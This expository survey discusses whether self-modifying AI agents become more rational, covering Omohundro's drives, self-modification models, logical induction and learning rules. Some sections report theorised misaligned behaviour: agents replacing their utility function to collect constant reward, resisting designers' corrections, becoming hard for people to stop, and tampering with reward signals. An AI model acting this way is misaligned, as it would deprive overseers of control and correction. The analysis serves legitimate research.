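In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro claims that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, express them as a utility function and try to act rationally in pursuit of it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, sets out the reasoning:

1. A change to a system's software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm improves its performance for good, so the system has a strong reason to look for such changes.
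2. A change that slightly altered its goals would also last, and by its present goals it would do lasting harm. The system therefore studies itself carefully before changing anything.
3. Its later versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. Its designers may have left them buried in some complicated algorithm, so the system writes them out.
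4. Goals conflict. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function records the weights.
5. A system whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing, as the flat-hunter did. It will want to remove faults like this from itself.

Omohundro thinks self-inspection removes faults more thoroughly than outside pressure does. Competition and natural selection weed out only the faults that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a system examining its own code can look for every fault that anyone might exploit. He expects such a system to remove all of these faults, unless doing so takes too many resources, and to end up close to the rational agent of economics.

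An agent that rewrites itself would avoid the problem that most agents never meet a trader with the right goods and information to exploit them. But if it weighs the effort of each repair, it has little reason to fix a fault that nobody will ever exploit. Bales made the same point about hypothetical traders. The argument supports fixing the faults that cause large losses first, but it doesn't show how many of the others the agent would fix.

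Once the system has a written utility function, Omohundro expects it to guard that function closely. Otherwise a random error or a suggestion from an arsonist might give an agent that loves books the goal of burning them. He describes three unusual cases in which an agent might change its function. The function might reward the agent for storing a different one. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. The agent might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies, because a credible threat would deter them.

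### From a theorem to a drive

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks the argument shows less than Omohundro claims. In *AI prediction case study 5*, he distinguishes the weak claim that an AI system could develop these drives from the strong claim that it very probably would. He finds the weak claim well supported, because every step makes the chess machine better at chess. The strong claim requires the system to aim to become an expected utility maximiser, and the expected utility theorem does not show that it would. The theorem shows at most that other agents or the environment could exploit a system that isn't one.

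Armstrong gives several reasons why such a system might not rewrite itself. No real system can calculate the expected utility of every action, so the system would get only part of the benefit of rewriting itself. It might also belong to a group whose members have agreed to give up some individual rationality for cohesion.

Becoming a maximiser can also be dangerous, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything that its utility function omits if doing so brings even the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose a household robot balances several concerns by habit. It writes itself a utility function that covers cleanliness and safety but omits the family's privacy. Its successor will put a camera in every bedroom if that lowers the risk of an accident by one in a billion. A robot that does not fully understand itself can't be sure it has left nothing out, so it may reasonably decide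 against the change.

Armstrong's most damaging point is that a system that is not yet an expected utility maximiser may not mind small losses. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. A system that was equally hard to exploit would gain little from perfect consistency. Only a maximiser is certain to object to even a small avoidable loss, and Omohundro assumes that the imperfect system would object too.

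Armstrong also argues that if every capable agent had these drives, people should have them too, yet many make no effort to become more rational and some avoid it. He cites the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can't edit their brains, and someone who gives up some reasoning ability for pleasure may value reasoning as a means to other things.

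Armstrong still thinks Omohundro's model is useful. He compares it to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified people. A designer can ask where a particular system would depart from the model, and whether that would make the system safer.

### A ceiling on self-improvement

In 2019, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger examined the general thesis behind this dispute, convergent rationality, in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*.

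Suppose a program learns to label pictures, and its score is the share it gets right. Some pictures are ambiguous, so skill alone will never bring the score to 100 per cent. The program could get there by tampering with the test so that every picture showed a cat. An agent that wanted accuracy above all else would do this if it could. Krueger reports that, in his experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. A strong form of the thesis predicts that they would start to do so with more capacity and training, but he suspects this is wrong.

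His alternative is that imperfect agents sometimes try to become more rational but cannot get past a certain level by their own efforts. He compares this to infinite numbers. Mathematicians write ω for the first number after all the counting numbers (1, 2, 3, ...). Adding 1 to a counting number always gives another counting number, so counting up from 1 never reaches ω, though adding 1 to ω gives ω + 1. Similarly, an agent might need to start above that level of rationality to improve beyond it.

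One reader of the post described an agent that might be stuck like this. At every moment, it cares only about the next hour. If it builds a successor, it will want one that forever cares about the first hour after the successor's creation. The successor is more consistent, because its goals no longer shift over time, but it is no more far-sighted.

Krueger offers the ceiling as a conjecture. He does not define levels of rationality and acknowledges that rationality has more than one dimension. He doubts convergence mainly because much of an agent's rationality seems to be a design choice. Designers can build an agent that looks only one step ahead or can consider only certain hypotheses, and it isn't clear that more computing power would remove these limits.

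Krueger also suggests that random changes and evolution-like pressures might carry AI systems across a boundary they would never choose to cross. The agent that cares about one hour sees no benefit in caring about the next day. But a copying error might produce an agent that does, and if far-sighted agents survive better, they will spread. The population would become more far-sighted even though no agent had improved by its own judgement. He concludes that analysing ideal reasoners may be less useful in practice than it appears.

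### An agent that is certain 51 is prime

A commenter on the post, dxu, argued that agents do tend to remove their faults when they build successors. Suppose an agent is fully rational except that its designers made it certain that 51 is prime, when in fact 51 = 3 × 17. Its credence in this claim is 1, so no evidence can change it.

Dxu argues that the agent's successor will not share its fixed belief that 51 is prime. The agent thinks any competent reasoner can work this out, so it sees no need to write it into the successor's code. The successor then divides 51 by 3 and finds that 51 is not prime.

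Whether this happens depends on how the agent builds its successor. If it designs the successor from scratch, dxu's argument works. If it copies its own code and edits only the parts that look faulty, the belief survives, because the agent doesn't see it as a fault. Careful testing would also preserve the error, because when the successor reports that 51 is divisible by 3, the agent will conclude that the successor's arithmetic is broken and repair it.

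Self-modification can remove preferences too. In another of dxu's examples, an agent wants to make paperclips but also strongly dislikes any future in which someone prints a certain string of 64 random-looking characters. Nobody would print the string by chance, but an enemy who knew about the dislike could threaten to. The agent may therefore satisfy this preference best by building a successor that lacks it.

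Dxu acknowledges that these agents are almost perfectly rational, except for one small added fault, and that agents further from the ideal, such as people, may not repair themselves in this way. The examples are therefore compatible with Krueger's ceiling. Agents can also replace a faulty decision rule with one that keeps traces of the old rule. This problem is part of the question of which rational agent would result.

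### Three ways to judge a rewrite

An agent that wants to improve itself has to evaluate possible rewrites of itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates them.

In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and chooses whether to keep its current program or install another for the next step. The utility of each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor, γ, once for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at the next step counts as 0.9 now, and a utility of 1 at the step after that counts as 0.81. A utility of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any agent can get.

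One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text window and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step on average by playing properly, and would earn 0.1 per step if it stopped caring about the game. Suppose also that the replacement takes no time. The agent might value it in any of three ways:

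| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Program it expects to act later | Value of staying the same | Value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent earns 0.6 now and 0.1 per step from then on. It values the later earnings at 1, multiplies that by 0.9, and adds the 0.6 to get 1.5.

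Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any environment, the hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to install a utility function that always returns 1. After that, it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep collecting its worthless points, and it may be hard for people to stop it.

The ignorant agent assumes that its present program will choose all its later actions, so it overlooks the effect of replacing that program. It provably assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how they rewrite its program. It has no desire to damage itself, but also no reason to avoid it, so it might install a useless program by accident.

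The result for the realistic agent is more encouraging. If its first program is optimal, every program it later installs will take actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent considers a program that would choose badly in some situation it might reach. The agent foresees the bad choice and judges it by its present utility function, so the new program has a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent will not install it. The same reasoning applies to every later program.

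This supports Omohundro's claim that rational agents preserve their goals, provided that they foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge those effects by their present goals. The theorem covers only what the agent actually does, so a later program may still choose badly in situations it should never reach. The model also assumes that the agent knows which program each action will install. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it sends false rewards.

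A realistic agent can preserve faults as well. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility as judged by its current beliefs, even though exploring might have shown those beliefs to be wrong.

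### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents starts with a perfect agent and shows that it stays perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* what happens to an agent that is almost perfect. They use the same model and consider four kinds of error:

- Imperfect optimisation: the expected value of what the agent chooses is up to ε below the best available.
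- A wrong utility function: the utility that the agent assigns to a step differs from the correct one by up to ε.
- Wrong beliefs: the probability that the agent gives to any set of possible next observations is off by up to ε.
- Impatience: the agent's discount factor is lower than the correct one.

The table gives the most that each agent can lose, out of a possible 10, when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The impatient agent's figure is based on a correct discount factor of 0.91, which raises the possible total to about 11.

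| Error | Upper limit on the loss at step *t* | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 at step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at any step |
| Impatience | A longer formula | About 0.84 at any step |

The loss at a given step is the value the agent fails to get from then on, as measured at that step. For the imperfect optimiser, the limit on this loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.10 at step 23 and about 1.0 at step 45. It reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. An agent that could not modify itself and always chose within 0.01 of the best option would never lose more than 0.01 by this measure.

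The limit grows because the agent discounts the future. Suppose it considers installing a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing. Measured at step 67, the loss is 10, but at step 1 it counts as only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. An agent that can overlook a difference of 0.01 may therefore install the program. If it had kept its original program, it would have chosen again at step 67, when the loss would have counted in full.

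The agent can also overlook a disaster that comes early, if it is unlikely enough. Suppose, in an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, that the agent's first observation has a 0.001 chance of being an alarm. If the alarm sounds, a new program earns nothing from the next step on. Otherwise it works perfectly. Adopting this program lowers expected value by 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is again small enough to overlook. The growing limits above apply to the average loss over possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent can lose far more.

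The agent's later programs may repeat the other errors but do not make them larger, because an agent that optimises perfectly will not install a program that it considers worse. A utility function that is off by 0.01 can make the agent overvalue one option and undervalue another by 0.01 each. The agent then loses up to 0.02 per step, which adds up to 0.2 over the whole future.

These figures are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. For example, they describe a case in which random errors in the utility function lead to an expected loss of 0.05 instead of 0.2. They also calculate expected losses for random errors in beliefs, but not for imperfect optimisation, where the limit grows. They assume that the agent can install any program at any time and that nobody corrects it. They suspect that losses would grow in a similar way in more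 realistic models, but leave this for later work.

How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care that much less about later steps, the agent has lost only 0.01 by their standards, and there is no problem. If they added discounting because the distant future was too hard to calculate, they may get an agent that does well at first and badly from then on.

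Together, the two papers imply that a perfectly rational agent will stay as it is, but not that an almost perfectly rational agent will become more rational. In the worst case, such an agent becomes steadily less rational.

### Approving a successor by proof

An agent could guard against such errors by making only the rewrites it has proved to be improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such an agent, called the Gödel machine. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its source code at any step, but only once it has proved that the change will increase its future expected utility. The machine would reject the program that fails at step 67, because that program's expected utility is slightly lower than the original's.

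The guarantee depends on the machine's axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is beneficial. Proofs about realistic programs are also very hard to find, so the machine might never rewrite itself.

There is a further difficulty when the new version will itself act on proofs. Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. An agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, since it is building the successor to find actions that it could not find itself. It therefore needs a general argument:

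1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that the successor takes is safe.

The agent can confirm the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line has the form "if T proves X, then X", and the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove a statement of this form only when T already proves X. The agent can therefore accept the second line for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. If T proved the second line for all actions, it would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

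Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1. An agent that uses T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and none can approve a successor with axioms as strong as its own.

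This is a precise case of an agent that cannot endorse better reasoning than its own. Krueger cites research on such successors as a sign that his comparison with infinite numbers may be stronger than it seems. But the obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. People trust one another's proofs without proving that mathematics is consistent, and an agent could likewise rely on strong evidence that its successor reasons well.

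### Testing changes instead

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It is a program that writes software, built around a language model that does not change. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the program from an archive, and that version changes its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

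The archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents, so a change that is harmful on its own can later be combined with another that makes it useful. This helps with the second-best problem. The bettor who corrected one fault at a time had to get worse before getting better, and a process that kept only improvements would have rejected the first correction.

Testing has drawbacks that proof does not. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and tries 20 changes to itself, each on a fresh random sample of 100 tasks. Even if none of the changes makes any difference, the best of the 20 will on average appear to improve the score by about 9 percentage points, by luck. A test also covers only the period it runs for, so a program that first fails at step 67 would pass a test of 50 steps. And tests of programming skill do not measure whether an agent's preferences or beliefs are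 consistent, so a higher score is not evidence that the agent has become more rational in those respects.

### Reasons not to improve

An agent may have good reason not to want a more capable successor. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Many researchers worry that people will build machines that are more capable than humans and have goals that conflict with human ones. Salib points out that a machine faces the same danger if it builds a more capable machine or turns itself into one.

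Suppose a system called AI1 makes paperclips and plans a better system, AI2. If AI1's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself, an AI2 with a copy of that goal would compete with AI1 for steel. The two could instead share a goal, such as maximising the total number of paperclips, but training may not give AI2 the intended goal. AI1's training rewarded it for making paperclips, and it may have come to value bending metal because bending usually produced them. AI2 might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. It would then make more paperclips than AI1, but AI1 would regard casting as a waste of metal.

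Learned goals drift this way in experiments. Salib describes a program that was rewarded in training for opening chests, in a setting that always had more chests than keys. Researchers then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

AI1 could avoid the problem if it could read its own goals and write them into AI2, as Omohundro expects. Salib doubts that a neural network could do this, because its learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. This is their main disagreement. Both expect a capable system to care about what its successor will want, but Omohundro thinks it will therefore clarify its goals, while Salib thinks it will stop improving itself.

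Whether a system stops depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving a successor the goals it intends. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because an agent only has to understand that it has goals and that a better agent might have different ones. Improving itself requires that understanding and expertise in machine learning. Passing on its goals is the hardest, because most ways of building a capable system give it the wrong goals. If he is right, AI systems of roughly human ability would put off improving themselves until they could pass on their goals. A system that learned to improve itself first would do so until it recognised the danger.

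This argument has several limits. Some improvements, such as faster hardware or a quicker algorithm that gives the same answers, leave an agent's goals unchanged. Salib accepts that better hardware is less risky, though he thinks great speed might change an agent's priorities. An agent with a simple, explicit goal could also check its successor more easily than one with complicated learned goals. And people may improve AI systems regardless of what the systems would choose. Part of Salib's evidence for the order of the three abilities is that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not yet very good at machine-learning research, and GPT-4 is a poor guide to later models.

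An agent that could read its own inconsistent goals might still not repair them. As Bales observed, a successor without the flat-hunter's circular preferences would sometimes choose a flat that the flat-hunter likes less. If the flat-hunter were as cautious as Salib expects, it might refuse the repair.

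## Learning rules that approach rational behaviour

An agent that rewrites itself has to judge each change using the same beliefs and preferences that may be at fault. An agent that follows a learning rule avoids this difficulty by applying a fixed procedure to the results of its choices, which changes its behaviour even if it never works out what it was doing wrong. Mathematicians have proved that, under a few such rules, an agent can start with poor choices or inconsistent beliefs and end up close to some rational standard.

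### Learning from losses

Suppose the agent with the umbrella doesn't know how often it rains. Each morning it follows one of three strategies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, or carry it when the forecast predicts rain. We can convert its utilities into losses between 0 and 1, where staying dry without the umbrella has a loss of 0, carrying the umbrella has a loss of 0.2, and getting soaked has a loss of 1.

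One rule it could use is multiplicative weights, which some researchers call exponential weights or Hedge. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) sets out the update, which comes to this:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. Each day, pick a strategy at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. At the end of the day, work out the loss that each strategy would have had, including the ones not picked.
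4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number, the learning rate. Then go back to step 2.

Let η be 0.5. On the first day it rains, as forecast. Never carrying the umbrella has a loss of 1, and the other two strategies each have a loss of 0.2. The weights become 0.905 for always carrying it, 0.607 for never carrying it and 0.905 for following the forecast, so the agent picks them with probabilities of about 37, 25 and 37 per cent. After 100 correctly forecast days, 30 of them wet, the strategies' total losses are 20, 30 and 6, in the same order. The agent then follows the forecast about 99.9 per cent of the time.

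Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, point out that algorithms in many fields work this way. The main result about the rule concerns regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy in its set. In a textbook of 2006, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give an upper limit on it, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. With N strategies and T rounds,

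```
regret  ≤  (ln N)/η  +  ηT/8
```

The first term is large if the agent learns slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to a few bad days. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and their sum as small as possible:

```
regret  ≤  √(T × ln N / 2)
```

The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which can never be smaller than the weight of the best strategy. Each day the sum shrinks by an amount that depends on the learner's expected loss, so heavy losses would make it very small. The learner therefore can't have lost much more than the best strategy did.

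With 10 strategies, the regret is at most about 34 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.034 per round. After 100,000 rounds, it is at most 0.0034 per round. The number of strategies matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. With a million strategies, the two per-round bounds are 0.083 and 0.0083.

The theorem holds for any weather, even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses each day's losses, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random pick. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that the limit is tight, so no better proof could lower it. Varying the learning rate over time could reduce the worst case by at most a third.

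The rule would also protect the flat-hunter. Suppose a trader offers it 1,000 flat swaps at a price of 1 each, and its two strategies are to accept every swap and to refuse every swap. If its loss is the money it pays, refusing every swap has a total loss of 0, so under the rule it should expect to pay for no more than about 19 swaps. It can do this without giving up its circular preferences.

But low regret means only that the learner does about as well as the best strategy in its set. If the umbrella agent's set had not included following the forecast, its best strategy over those 100 days would have been to carry the umbrella every day. It could then have had no regret and still lost more than three times as much as an agent that followed the forecast.

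The agent also has to know how the strategies it didn't pick would have done. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the small regret of exponential weights perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning, and stresses that the learner sees every strategy's loss after each round. This is easy when the agent is choosing whether to take an umbrella, since it can see whether it rained. It is harder when the agent is choosing a flat, since it never lives in the ones it didn't rent.

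### A market in logical statements

Multiplicative weights improves an agent's choices but not the consistency of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the main model of beliefs that start out incoherent and become coherent.

Limited reasoners cannot avoid one kind of incoherence. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly have a credence of 10 per cent that it is a 7. But if the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and under the axioms of probability, credence in a consequence cannot be lower than credence in what implies it. A coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Only a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs can meet this standard.

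Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, which they describe in terms of a stock market. For every statement in some formal language, there is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in the statement is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. The market has three other parts:

- A slow process publishes proved theorems, a few more each day.
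- Traders are computer programs that see the prices up to the present day and place orders. An efficient trader is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
- On any given day some statements remain unsettled, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values. A trader exploits the market if this range never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit as time goes on.

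A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation is certain to lose $0.20 whenever a trader sells it a share of each. That alone makes it irrational by de Finetti's standard. The logical induction criterion allows this loss on any finite number of days, but the agent can't keep the same prices forever, because the trader's profit would then have no limit. A reasoner can therefore satisfy the criterion while it is still incoherent, as long as it eventually corrects the fault.

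The agent that is certain 51 is prime would also have to change its mind if it were a logical inductor. A trader can sell it a share in that statement every day for $1. If 51 were prime, the trader would break even. Once the theorem that 51 = 3 × 17 appears, every share is worthless and the trader has made $1 a day without any risk. An agent that revised its beliefs by conditionalization could never lower a credence of 1.

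Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, whatever process publishes the theorems. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would gain nothing by trading. Such prices might not exist if traders could react to them abruptly. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. The model therefore requires orders to change smoothly as prices change, so that between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither.

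Two theorems describe where the credences end up.

The convergence theorem states that the price of each statement approaches a limit. If one price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a single share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market.

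The limit coherence theorem states that the settled prices obey the axioms of probability. Theorems have a price of 1 and contradictions a price of 0. If two statements can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. If the separate prices settled at 0.3 and 0.4 but the combined price settled at 0.8, a trader could sell the combined share and buy the two separate ones, gaining 10 cents a day for ever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the proof as the standard Dutch book argument translated into the language of traders.

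A reasoner could eventually be right about every theorem by giving every statement a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appeared. Unlike this reasoner, a logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs appear. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. The only way to prove the claim for a particular input is then to run the program on it. Even so, a logical inductor's credence on day *n* that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the run would take another million years. For digits of π that no efficient method can predict, its credence that a given digit is 7 approaches 10 per cent.

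Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It finds patterns by going through every possible efficient trader, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular question. It also forms beliefs but does not choose actions.

### From beliefs to choices

One might try to turn a logical inductor into an agent by having it take the action with the highest expected utility according to its credences. The problem is that no theorem or observation ever settles what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

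Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is any rule that names an option for each decision, its recommendation, and a reward to expect, its promise. The list might contain every rule that a computer can apply within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

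- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the certain payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. That prediction is always right, so no test can refute the hypothesis, and from some point on the agent must estimate its reward to be at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, choosing them earns only 0.5 on average, so it must take the certain payment almost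 every time.

Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts a reward of 0.9. The actual reward falls short by 0.4 on average, or about 40 in total after 100 tests, so the agent has good reason to reject the hypothesis. It must still test the hypothesis occasionally, but it can do so less and less often.

Neither condition would be enough alone. Without coverage, the agent could take the digit every time and correctly estimate 0.5. Without the ban on overestimation, it could estimate 1 every time. No hypothesis could then promise more, so the agent would never have to test one.

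Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if each decision includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and such an agent can efficiently recognise that option and calculate the minimum, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of those minimums. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, since an agent that can always decline and keep what it has will, on average, end up with at least that much. The result also holds for options with unpredictable rewards, which the agent learns to value at their average.

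The standard sometimes conflicts with low regret. Suppose a deterministic program repeatedly chooses between option A, which pays 0.5, and option B. Option B pays 1 if a perfect predictor predicts that the program will choose A, and 0 if it predicts B.

| How often the program picks B | Average reward | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always | 0 | 0.50 |

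When the program picks A, its regret can include the 1 it missed from option B, although it could never have received that 1. Picking B half the time gives the lowest regret but halves the reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to pick A almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is never wrong. A program could achieve low regret here if it had a source of randomness that the predictor couldn't foresee, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality requires an agent to randomise.

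They also show that two of these agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperating, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. Cooperation is only one possible outcome under the theorem, since the agents can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone.

An agent that meets this standard is much easier to build than one that meets Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality. Oesterheld and colleagues give a method that works for any suitable list of hypotheses, but it makes the agent behave sensibly only in the long run.

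### When a coherent agent stops learning

In all of these models, the agent can start out faulty. A Bayesian agent, by contrast, has coherent credences from the start and keeps them coherent by conditionalization, so learning gives it more information but can't make it more coherent.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes multiplicative weights as starting with a prior distribution over strategies and replacing it with a posterior after each round. If a strategy's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the learning rate η is 1, this update is exactly Bayes' rule. But the regret theorem limits how much worse the learner can do than any of its strategies, whatever happens, whereas a Bayesian agent is only guaranteed to do best in expectation under its own prior, which is little help if the prior is bad.

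*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a poor prior can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed as a model of perfect intelligence. AIXI has unlimited computing power, gives some credence to every environment that a computer could simulate, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. For almost any fixed policy, Leike and Hutter can construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow that policy and never try anything else.

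In the two-lever example, lever 1 pays 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that lever 2, unknown to the agent, always pays, and that the agent's prior combines an ordinary prior over environments with one added environment, "hell". Hell behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent pulls lever 1, but never pays again once the agent pulls lever 2. The agent gives hell a credence of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior ε/(1 + ε), which are about 95 and 5 per cent if ε is 0.05.

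The agent then reasons as follows, with values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1:

1. Under hell, pulling lever 2 is worth 0. Under the ordinary prior, it is worth at most 1. Its expected value is therefore at most about 0.05.
2. Pulling lever 1 is worth about 0.6 in either case.
3. So the agent pulls lever 1. The result is equally likely under hell and under the ordinary prior, so its credences in them stay at 95 and 5 per cent.

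The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never learns that lever 2 is better. It would try something else only if it expected lever 1 to pay less than ε. In an earlier example, an ideal agent started with lever 2 because exploring had the higher expected value, but that choice depended on its prior as well as its rationality.

A money pump or a Dutch book would reveal no fault in this agent. It learns to predict the results of its own actions perfectly, since it is wrong only about actions it never takes. Yet it can do worse than chance. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. The dogmatic prior keeps it on a policy that gets only every third digit right, while random guessing would get half right.

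The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by the threat of hell, so it learns to predict such digits well. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look far enough ahead. But Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents in general are vulnerable to dogmatic priors, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to further classes of environment.

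One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does this. Whatever its prior, its average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches. However, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where even the best possible performance achieves almost nothing.

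A boundedly rational inductive agent would discover lever 2, because it would have to test a hypothesis that recommended lever 2 and predicted a reward of 1, which is higher than the agent's own estimate. But it would also have to pull the lever if hell were real. The criterion would not count the resulting ruin as a failure, since it depends only on the reward for the current decision. In an environment with irreversible mistakes, an agent can't be sure of both finding the better lever and avoiding the trap.

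### Deadlines, designers and goals

Only some of the theorems give a guarantee after a finite number of rounds. The regret bound holds for every number of rounds, so we can calculate how far the learner may still be from its best strategy after, for example, 1,000 rounds.

Logical inductors have no such schedule, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that none can exist. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any level short of certainty, such as 99 per cent, the day after which the inductor's credence in the theorem would stay above that level. We could then find out whether any statement was a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking whether the credence was still too low after one of the calculated days. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the credence in a statement that is not a theorem settles somewhere below 1. But logicians have known since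 the 1930s that no program can decide in general which statements are theorems of arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory offers no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

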